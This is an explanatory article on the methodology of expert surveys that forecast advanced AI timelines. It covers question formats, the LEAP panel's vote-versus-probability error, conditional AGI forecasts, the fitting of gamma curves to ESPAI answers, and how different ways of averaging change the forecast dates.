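A survey can also offer a few time periods and ask people to pick one. This format led to a public dispute about whether AI experts expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They asked for the years in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could select any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

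In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought these results were misleading, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence and gave them four answers to choose from. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a 41% response rate.

| Answer | Number of respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
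| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* with a headline stating that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that Etzioni's survey is entirely consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. They point out that Etzioni never asked about a threat, and that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" while being worried about the risk.

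Dafoe was not a neutral party. FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked, describes him as one of its research associates. But the arithmetic supports the reply. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040, and superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years. Treating these medians as one person's beliefs, and assuming that the delay doesn't depend on the arrival date, the chance of superintelligence by 2040 is at most

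50% × 75% = 37.5%

In 2016, 2040 was 24 years away, so someone with these beliefs would have thought superintelligence was more likely than not to take longer than that. They would probably have chosen "in more than 25 years", as most of Etzioni's respondents did.

Etzioni's format doesn't show this agreement because it collects no probabilities. A person who sees a 45% chance of superintelligence within 25 years may pick the same answer as one who sees a 1% chance. That answer also covers everything from 26 years to many centuries. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years away no matter when they are made, so a slight change of opinion could move many people across the 25-year boundary.

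Choosing a date doesn't commit a respondent to certainty, so Dafoe and Russell overinterpret the same answers when they suggest that the headline could have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance, but 16.5% did so for a 90% chance. The number of people who seem to rule out a milestone therefore depends on the probability specified in the question.

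Etzioni's question didn't specify a level of confidence. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, observes that Etzioni's results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's if we treat the question as asking about a 90% chance. However, Walsh thinks the ambiguous wording and broad time periods make it hard to conclude much.

An earlier poll preserved more detail by offering a longer list of answers. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants estimated when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the results, which Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organizers, 11% chose 26 to 50 years, 41% chose more than 50 years, and another 41% chose "never". Etzioni's list would have combined the first two groups, although a milestone 30 years away and one 200 years away call for very different plans.

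Walsh's own survey used Müller and Bostrom's definition and asked for the dates of a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, but the only answers offered were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". He interpolated to estimate the medians. For a 50% chance, the median was 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2065 among 101 robotics experts, about two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Walsh had expected later dates because his sample contained fewer people committed to building general AI. The different list of answers might also have contributed, but we can't separate the two explanations because no one was randomly assigned to one survey or the other.

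The list causes a clearer problem for the 90% forecasts, which Walsh gives as 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for robotics experts. Respondents couldn't choose a specific year after 2100, so these exact dates depend on which year the calculation used to stand for "after 2100".

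## What changes when a forecast is conditional or is about other experts' opinions?

ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom, and Walsh all asked experts when a milestone would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked experts two less direct kinds of question. One is what share of their fellow experts will hold a certain view in 2030. The other is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, will arrive if it arrives before 2100. The answers are easy to misreport as ordinary forecasts. The institute did this itself in November 2025, when it reported a forecast of experts' opinions as the probability of rapid AI progress.

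### Who is on the panel

Both questions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025 and surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. The researchers invited the kind of people policymakers would consult about AI, and 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests.

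LEAP requires more work from its experts than ESPAI does. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, which has five or six forecasting questions, and experts also explain their answers in writing. They receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts.

Experts with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were overrepresented on the panel. They made up 28% of the experts who responded, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for this and saw no meaningful change in the results.

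To award prizes for accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute has to establish what happened, which is easy for some questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question about whether AI will cause a major disaster by 2050, which records of deaths and damage could largely settle.

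No measurement can settle whether AI progress as a whole was slow or rapid. For questions like this, the institute plans to use the panel's own later judgment as the answer. Panelists therefore predict what LEAP panelists will say, and the institute can score their predictions once the panel has given that judgment.

### How 23% of panelists became a 23% chance

In the first survey, panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and does years of research in days or weeks.

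The institute then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, experts predicted that 28% would choose slow and 23% rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute usually reports medians, but here it used means so that the three figures would add up to 100%. The middle half of the answers for the rapid scenario ran from 10% to 30%.

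When Murphy and colleagues released their paper on November 10, 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. They used this as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, some of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. A footnote instead described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

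In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, first criticized the choice of scenarios and then, on November 20, questioned whether the answers were probabilities at all. Bouchard pointed out that an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote doesn't give that candidate a 55% chance of winning. One of the paper's authors had already defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that researchers had used panels' judgments to score forecasts before.

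A second forum writer, who writes as titotal, then took up the argument with the institute and persuaded it to change the paper. By December 2, the paper instead stated that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A few days later, titotal set out the full case in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

### Why the two figures differ

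If every expert were certain that the panel's 2030 vote would match the average forecast, they would all expect about 166 of the 339 panelists to choose the moderate scenario, 95 the slow and 78 the rapid. They would therefore give the rapid scenario zero chance of winning the most votes, even though each of them had answered 23% for it.

The table shows three forecasters with different beliefs who would all expect the rapid scenario to get 23% of the vote on average.

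| What the forecaster believes | Expected vote for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| The panel is certain to split 49% moderate, 28% slow, 23% rapid | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone chooses rapid, and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 60% chance that rapid narrowly wins with 38%, and otherwise almost nobody chooses it | 23% | 60% |

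The expected vote sets an upper limit on the chance of winning. With three options, the winner needs more than a third of the votes, so a scenario with a 75% chance of winning would have an expected vote of at least 25%. An expected vote of 23% is therefore consistent with any chance of winning from 0% to about 69% (23 / 33.3).

The chance that progress will really be rapid is different again, because the panel could misjudge it. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it if it weren't. Then

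expected vote = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In an example close to one of titotal's, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote for "rapid" is 23% × 86% + 77% × 20%, or about 35%. This forecaster should therefore answer 35% to LEAP's question, despite giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

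We can also use the formula to work out p from an answer of 23%. With the same assumptions about the panel, p would be less than 5%. If 90% of panelists would recognize rapid progress and 10% would report it when there was none, p would be 16%. If panelists were reluctant to call progress rapid, so that only 60% would do so when it was and 5% when it wasn't, p would be 33%. The answer equals p only if the panel makes no errors or the two kinds of error cancel out.

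The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP penalizes the square of the error, so forecasters do best by giving their average expectation, which is 35% in titotal's example. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, because the forecaster thinks 20% is the more likely of the two results. titotal objects that a survey shouldn't be a maths problem.

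### What did panelists think they were answering?

Few panelists are likely to have done these calculations, and some probably answered a different question. The scenarios and instructions ran to three and a half pages and didn't repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, one of the superforecasters, later admitted that he had misread it. The paper's authors, who knew the question far better than someone seeing it for the first time, had also described it incorrectly.

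The corrected paper accurately describes what was asked, but the correction can't show how many panelists understood the question. If some gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted the vote, the 23% average mixes the two.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison. Its survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, used the same three scenarios but asked respondents for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%, all lower than the 23% from LEAP's experts.

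Asking people to predict how a panel will vote may raise the figure for an unlikely scenario, because some panelists will probably choose it even if it doesn't happen. The gap between the two surveys is consistent with this, but different people answered them, months apart, so the wording may not explain the gap. Differences between professions are a less likely explanation, since Murphy and colleagues found that economists, computer scientists, industry employees and policy researchers mostly gave similar forecasts.

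Karger and colleagues also simplify their results when they write that the average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, without mentioning that an imagined panel would judge the outcome. This is less misleading here because respondents at least gave probabilities, but it still assumes that the panel would judge correctly.

The words "best match" create another difficulty. Someone could choose "rapid" in 2030 even if AI hasn't cured any cancers, as long as the world looks more like that scenario than the other two. Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that making it the lowest option could raise people's expectations. One of the paper's authors replied that "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than the scenario describes, and that some respondents thought AI had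 already reached that level. The institute agreed to clarify that its figures were about the best match.

### Is it still useful to ask about the panel?

Ezra Karger, one of the LEAP researchers, gave titotal several reasons for asking the question this way. One was that without a result to score, the institute can't reward accuracy or find out which groups forecast well. Karger also imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who would say progress was rapid whatever happened. We would learn little from Bob's own verdict, but he might still predict his colleagues' verdict well, and the institute could pay him for doing so.

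This is a good reason to include such a question, but not to treat the answer as Bob's view of AI. As titotal points out, one forecaster might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel is reliable, while another might give the same answer because they think the panelists choose at random. These two forecasters could disagree completely about the future of AI.

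titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then asking which one the panel is most likely to choose and how many panelists would recognize rapid progress if it happened. Only the questions about the panel could be scored, but the direct question would show what experts believe. The extra questions would make a demanding survey longer, though titotal says that one of them could be dropped.

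Karger also objected that critics were giving one question too much attention. The paper had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that the error doesn't overturn them. The finding that experts expect slower progress than company leaders, for example, also draws on forecasts about white-collar jobs. But the 23% figure was one of the few in the paper about AI progress in general, so people are likely to quote it on its own.

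### When will AGI arrive, if it arrives?

The AGI question in LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, avoided the confusion between votes and probabilities. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. Respondents could answer this directly whether they expected a close vote or a landslide. The survey then asked them to assume this would happen and say when.

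In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median date of 2047.

In the heading above these results, the institute gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition, which appears only in the text below. Readers who see only the heading will probably think that experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050. To find the unconditional chance, we have to multiply:

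chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

For 2050, this is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The other dates work in the same way.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 / 80, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the date at about 2057. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 40% chance by 2047. If their dates are spread out like the experts', the chance would reach 50% in about 2054.

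The condition makes a difference of about seven years here, but it would matter much more if people were less confident that AGI would arrive this century. If they gave that a 60% chance instead of 80%, the conditional chance would have to reach 83% before the unconditional chance reached 50%. If they gave it less than 50%, the unconditional chance would not reach 50% before 2100.

The conditional date also hides the views of sceptics. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2100, but thinks that if it does, it will probably be by 2060. That person adds a date of 2060 to the conditional results, although their own 50% year is after 2100 or never. The ESPAI forecast for HLMI is also conditional, on science continuing without major disruption, but we can't convert it in the same way without a probability for that condition.

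### Why multiplying medians is only approximate

The calculation above multiplies two medians, which can give the wrong result because the expert with the median probability of AGI may not be the one with the median date. The two invented groups of three experts below show how.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | | | |
| Expert A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
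| Expert B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert C | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| **Second group** | | | |
| Expert D | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert E | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert F | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both groups have a median of 80% in the first column and 50% in the second, so multiplying the medians gives 40% for each. But the experts' median unconditional forecast is 47.5% in the first group and 25% in the second.

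The shortcut would be exact if the experts who thought AGI more likely also always expected it sooner. That seems roughly plausible, so 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate, but the 2057 date could easily be off by several years. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers together before taking the median.

### How strict is LEAP's definition of AGI?

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 human performance, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The system has to beat that person on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and running it can cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

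| | LEAP's AGI | ESPAI's HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | Every task |
| Share of tasks | At least 90% in each occupation | All |
| Human standard | 90th-percentile professional | Human workers |
| Cost | Up to five times human labor | Less than human labor |
| Availability | On the market | Feasible |

Some parts of LEAP's definition should make its date later than a looser definition would. A system that beat the best lawyers, accountants and programmers wouldn't count if it fell short in even one other office job. It would also have to be on sale, and most of the panel would have to agree that it met the standard, which could take time if the evidence was mixed.

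Other parts of LEAP's definition should make its date earlier than HLMI's. The definition leaves out physical work, which would require capable robots, and a system that did $100 of human work for $400 would qualify as AGI but not as HLMI. The 90% threshold could also matter a great deal, since raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the median wait in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee.

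On balance, LEAP's milestone looks easier to reach than HLMI, because it covers much less work and allows higher costs. Yet the latest ESPAI forecast for HLMI is 2042, earlier than both LEAP's conditional date of 2050 and the rough unconditional date of 2057. This may be because LEAP's definition mentions "every" occupation, and ESPAI's respondents gave much later dates when they had to think about occupations. Other possible reasons are that the surveys reached different people and that LEAP reports medians while ESPAI averages probabilities.

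The institute also gives a shorter definition in a footnote, which describes AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a profession is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no limit on cost and doesn't require the system to meet its standard in every occupation. Someone who quotes the 2050 date with the footnote's definition would therefore describe a different milestone and leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree AGI exists before 2100.

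## How are three answers turned into a full probability curve?

ESPAI's two question formats produce answers that can't be averaged directly, such as "20 years" and "30%". Before combining them, ESPAI's team uses the fitted curves, which give a probability for every year, to estimate what each person would have said in the other format.

Comparing waves raises the same problem, because "within 10 years" meant by 2026 in the first survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey. Measuring how opinion about 2040 changed between the two requires probabilities for a year that neither survey asked about. Pooling answers about tasks (HLMI) with answers about occupations (FAOL) also requires curves, even among people who supplied probabilities, because the last date offered was 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for FAOL.

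*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, gives another reason for using a full curve. If someone gives an event a high chance of happening by July 7 and it happens on July 14, the forecast looks bad when scored only on July 7, although it was just a week out. A curve also gives a probability for July 14, so a near miss no longer looks like a complete failure.

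A curve also contains information the respondents never gave. They typed three numbers into text boxes and never saw the curve analysts drew through them, so they couldn't object to it. Adamczewski suggests the raw answers may be the better guide for anyone interested in a single question in a single format.

### The gamma distribution

ESPAI's published analyses up to 2023 all used gamma distributions, in which the probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

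F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) × θ^k) × ∫ x^(k − 1) × e^(−x/θ) dx, with x running from 0 to t

Here k is the shape, θ is the scale, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. Doubling θ stretches the curve along the time axis, so it takes twice as long to reach any given probability. The shape controls how the yearly chance of a milestone arriving, given that it hasn't arrived yet, changes over time. That chance stays constant if k is 1, starts low and rises if k is above 1, and starts high and falls if k is below 1.

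People who supplied years for HLMI in 2023 gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 fits these medians very closely.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the answers | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Years on the curve | 4.9 | 20.0 | 52.8 |
| Probability on the curve at the year in the answer | 10.2% | 50.0% | 88.4% |

Someone who gave these answers would probably accept the curve as a fair description of their view.

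### Why some answers don't fit

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, to fit three answers. Changing the scale stretches all the time spans by the same factor, so only the shape affects the ratios between them. When the shape is 1.5, the 50% year is about 4 times as far away as the 10% year, and the 90% year is about 2.6 times as far away as the 50% year. If a respondent answers 5 years for 10% and 20 years for 50%, the ratio between those answers determines the shape, and the 20-year answer then determines the scale. A curve that matches both answers exactly puts the 90% year about 53 years away, whatever the respondent's third answer was.

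That works well for a third answer of 50, but not for 200. Adamczewski also tried the generalised gamma distribution, which has a third adjustable number. He found that it still couldn't match every set of three answers, although he has no proof of this.

He then ranked the published fits for people who had supplied years, from best to worst. The median fit was acceptable, but the worst 15% or so were very poor. In one of those poor fits, the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

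The two figures represent very different beliefs. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. Adamczewski calculates that the fitted curve multiplied those odds by 777, which makes them about 7,000 to 1. That is a 99.986% chance, which he must have truncated to 99.98%. The respondent thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the milestone would take more than 150 years, and the curve reduced this to about 1 in 7,000. The same change in odds would raise a 50% chance to more than 99.8%.

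### Two ways to measure a bad fit

When no curve matches all three answers, the analyst needs a rule for choosing the least bad one. Let p be the probability in an answer and q the probability on the curve at the same date. ESPAI's analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared error:

squared error = sum of (p − q)²

Adamczewski argues that they should have used log loss, which is also called cross-entropy:

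log loss = −sum of [p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Squared error penalizes a miss of 10 percentage points equally anywhere on the curve, so moving from 90% to almost 100% is no worse than moving from 50% to 60%. Log loss penalizes the 777-fold error about 27 times as much as a move from 50% to 60%, because the penalty keeps growing as the curve approaches certainty.

An invented respondent who answers 5, 20 and 200 years shows how this affects the choice. The table compares the gamma curve from the earlier example with one that has a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 100. Log loss is above zero even for a perfect fit, so the last column shows how far each curve's loss exceeds that of a perfect fit.

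| | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 200 years | Squared error | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| First curve | 10% | 50% | 99.997% | 0.010 | 0.72 |
| Second curve | 25% | 47% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.10 |

The first curve has a clearly lower squared error, although it matches two answers and misses the third. The second has a much lower log loss because it stays reasonably close to all three.

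Squared error barely penalizes a curve for overshooting the 90% answer, because the curve can overshoot by at most 10 points, which adds 0.01 to the error. The same is true of a curve that falls below the 10% answer. Missing the 50% answer can add up to 0.25. This is consistent with Adamczewski's finding in the real data that when a gamma curve fitted two answers exactly and missed the third, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. Fitting with log loss avoided these extreme failures.

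Because the curve is chosen by squared error, an answer of "never" can have no influence on it. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, but writes "never" for 90%, which the team enters as 100,000,000 years. Any gamma curve that comes near the first two answers will be at practically 100% by then, so the third answer adds the same 0.01 to the squared error for all of them. The best curve therefore matches the first two answers and reaches 90% after about 53 years, even though the respondent said the probability would never get that high.

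### Does the choice of curve change the forecast?

Adamczewski found that replacing squared error with log loss hardly changed the combined curve. Replacing the gamma curves with what he calls flexible distributions, smooth curves that pass through all three answers exactly, changed it only slightly more. He also tried the generalised gamma distribution and the two-parameter Weibull distribution, each with both error measures, and the combined curve again moved very little.

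The flexible distributions are Adamczewski's own proprietary method. He says they are based on interpolation, which means drawing a curve through given points, but he hasn't published the details. His code gets the curves from a paid service, and a stored copy of the results lets other people rerun the analysis without paying. They can check how he combined the curves, but not exactly how he drew each one between a respondent's answers. This matters less because the Weibull and generalised gamma, which are standard public methods, gave the same result. Adamczewski also reports that his own method made no difference, though he had some reason to hope it would.

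Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their 2019 data. Besides fitting gamma curves, they smoothed the answers with LOESS, a technique that doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve. The LOESS curve was less steep than their main forecast, but the year with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence stayed close to 2060 whichever method they used. Their comparison isolates the effect of fitting less well than Adamczewski's because they also changed how they combined the answers.

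Adamczewski has never seen a justification for choosing the gamma distribution over other families, and he is highly confident that exact fits are an improvement. But the choice of curve makes little difference to the published forecast date. Grace and colleagues still used gamma curves in the October 2025 journal version of their paper.

### Why do such bad fits matter so little?

Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand this, but his best explanation is that most of the curves fit the answers acceptably. In most of the cases he checked, about 80% of the differences between the answers and the curves were close to zero, although some leaned clearly in one direction.

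ESPAI averages the curves' probabilities, which probably also limits the effect of errors in individual curves. The 777-fold change in odds is a change of only 10 percentage points in probability. If 15% of respondents had curves that were 10 points too high in the same year, the average for that year would be 1.5 points too high. The combined HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so around 2047 it rises by half a point to two points a year. An error of 1.5 points would move the 50% year by about one to three years. An individual curve can be off by more than 10 points between two answers, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average.

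The HLMI date of 2047 also falls within the period that the survey asked about. It was 24 years away in 2023, and people who supplied probabilities gave them for 20 and 40 years ahead, so the curves only have to interpolate between two answers.

For FAOL, the fitted curves often have to extend far beyond the last answer. People who supplied probabilities gave medians of 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the survey doesn't directly show when someone with those views would expect a 50% chance. The table shows three curves that match these answers almost equally well. The log-normal is another standard family, with a longer tail, but Adamczewski doesn't name it.

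| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 93 years (by 2116) | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 28% | 142 years away |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 158 years away |
| Log-normal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 229 years away |

The Weibull and log-normal curves put this person's 50% year 87 years apart, but their probabilities for 2116, the published FAOL date, differ by only about 5 percentage points. Because ESPAI averages probabilities rather than dates, most of the 87-year gap does not carry over to the combined forecast.

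Even so, the FAOL date is less secure than the HLMI date because the combined curve for occupations is flatter. When Adamczewski reran the published method, the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. Shifting the curve by 2 or 3 percentage points could move the 50% year by at least several years. His FAOL date of 2110 is six years earlier than the published one, while his HLMI date of 2047 matches the published one.

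The 80% date for FAOL is even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks the milestone may never happen, and they advise readers to remember this when interpreting the distant part of a forecast. The person in the table gave only a 10% chance within 50 years, but their gamma curve reaches 90% at about 366 years.

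## How much does the method of averaging change the date?

After fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, an analyst has to combine hundreds of curves into one. Suppose three experts put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2045 at 90%, 20% and 5%. Three common methods of combining their answers produce different forecasts.

| Method | Calculation | Combined chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (90% + 20% + 5%) / 3 | 38% |
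| Median | The middle answer | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of (9 × 0.25 × 0.053), turned back into a probability | 33% |

An analyst could also average dates. If the same experts' 50% years are 2035, 2060 and 2500, the mean date is 2198 and the median is 2060.

In this example, the choice of method nearly doubles the probability and moves the date by 138 years. The choice matters much less for ESPAI's headline date. Using the median probability instead of the mean hardly changes the 50% year for tasks or for occupations in the 2023 data. But it can move the years for lower and higher probabilities by decades, and in one case by centuries.

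### Averaging probabilities

The mean of probabilities treats every expert as equally likely to be right. If you picked one of the three at random and adopted that person's view, your overall chance of HLMI by 2045 would be 38%. This makes sense when some experts probably understand the subject better than others but nobody knows which ones.

Differences between small probabilities have little effect on the mean. If the third expert's answer fell from 5% to 0.5%, that expert would think HLMI ten times less likely, but the mean would only fall from 38% to 37%. The median would stay at 20%.

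The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to such a change. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% becomes 9, 20% becomes 0.25 and 5% becomes about 0.053. For n experts, the method is

combined odds = (odds of expert 1 × odds of expert 2 × … × odds of expert n)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds / (1 + combined odds)

The three experts' combined odds are 0.49, a probability of 33%. Lowering the third answer to 0.5% cuts the result to 18%. The method therefore assumes that people who give extreme answers have good reasons for them. Adamczewski finds the method appealing in theory, but warns that these people may just be overconfident.

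One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same forecast whether we update on new evidence before or after combining the experts' answers. Suppose the experts learn something that is three times as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2045 as if it won't. They should all multiply their odds by three, which raises their probabilities to 96%, 43% and 14%. The geometric mean of odds then gives 60%, and we also get 60% if we combine the original answers first and then update. The mean of probabilities gives 51% if the experts update first and 65% if we combine first.

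A single answer of 0% or 100% can determine the geometric mean of odds. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero, so the result is 0% even if a thousand other people answer 50%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so it pushes the result to 100%. If a group includes both answers, the geometric mean of odds is undefined.

ESPAI's respondents often answered 0% or 100%. At least half of those asked for the chance of FAOL within 10 years answered 0%, and more than a quarter of those asked about automating retail sales by 2073 answered 100%. The fitted curves make the problem worse, because in almost any year many of them are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't distinguish them from those values. The rounding is also uneven, since a computer can store a probability of one in a billion billion but rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. A near-certain forecast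 that a milestone will have arrived can therefore become exactly 100%, while an equally confident forecast that it won't have arrived stays just above 0%.

An analyst can avoid these problems by capping the answers (winsorizing). With caps at 10% and 90%, the three experts' answers become 90%, 20% and 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 39%, close to the ordinary mean of the original answers (38%). In the ESPAI data, Adamczewski found that averaging the probabilities gave roughly the same curve as capping them near 10% and 90% and then taking the geometric mean of their odds, for both tasks and occupations.

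He considers this cap very severe, since the survey asks for the years at which the chance reaches 10% and 90%. It would be odd to ask for those probabilities and then treat anything beyond them as too extreme to trust. But caps of 1% and 99%, or 0.1% and 99.9%, would give very different curves, and choosing between them is a matter of judgment, so he rejects the method for a headline result.

### Averaging years

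In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a mean answer of 1,310 years and a median of 20. The mean and median are even further apart in Adamczewski's figures for the other questions.

| Years until | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | 41 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 20 | 1,310 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 50 | 457,000 |
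| 10% chance of FAOL | 40 | 508,000 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 100 | 1,010,000 |

A few "never" answers probably account for the largest of these means. About 860 people gave years for HLMI. With "never" entered as 100,000,000 years, four such answers would raise the mean by about 465,000 years, close to the mean in the table for a 90% chance. By the same arithmetic, about two, three and four of roughly 390 people probably answered "never" to the three FAOL questions, respectively.

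Apparently nobody answered "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, because one such answer would have raised the mean above 100,000 years. A single answer of a million years would be enough to explain most of the 1,310-year mean.

The geometric mean of the waits reduces the influence of very long ones but doesn't solve the problem. The three experts' 50% years are 12, 37 and 477 years after 2023, so the geometric mean of the waits is 60 years. If the third expert changed 2500 to "never", the analyst would have to make up a number of years to stand for "never", and the forecast would depend on that number. The result would be about 760 years if the analyst entered one million, or about 3,500 if the analyst entered 100 million.

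Another option is a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, to check whether the HLMI forecast had really moved between 2022 and 2023. Among the people who gave years, the change was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0001). They calculated the forecast itself by averaging probabilities.

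### Why averaging years gives a narrower forecast

Statisticians call the year in which a curve reaches a given probability a quantile, so they call averaging those years "averaging quantiles". Averaging probabilities instead can give a very different forecast, even when nobody writes "never".

Suppose one expert is sure HLMI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and another is sure it will arrive between 2070 and 2080. Each considers every date within their decade equally likely.

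| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Second expert | 2071 | 2075 | 2079 |
| Mean of probabilities | 2032 | Anywhere from 2040 to 2070 | 2078 |
| Mean of years | 2051 | 2055 | 2059 |

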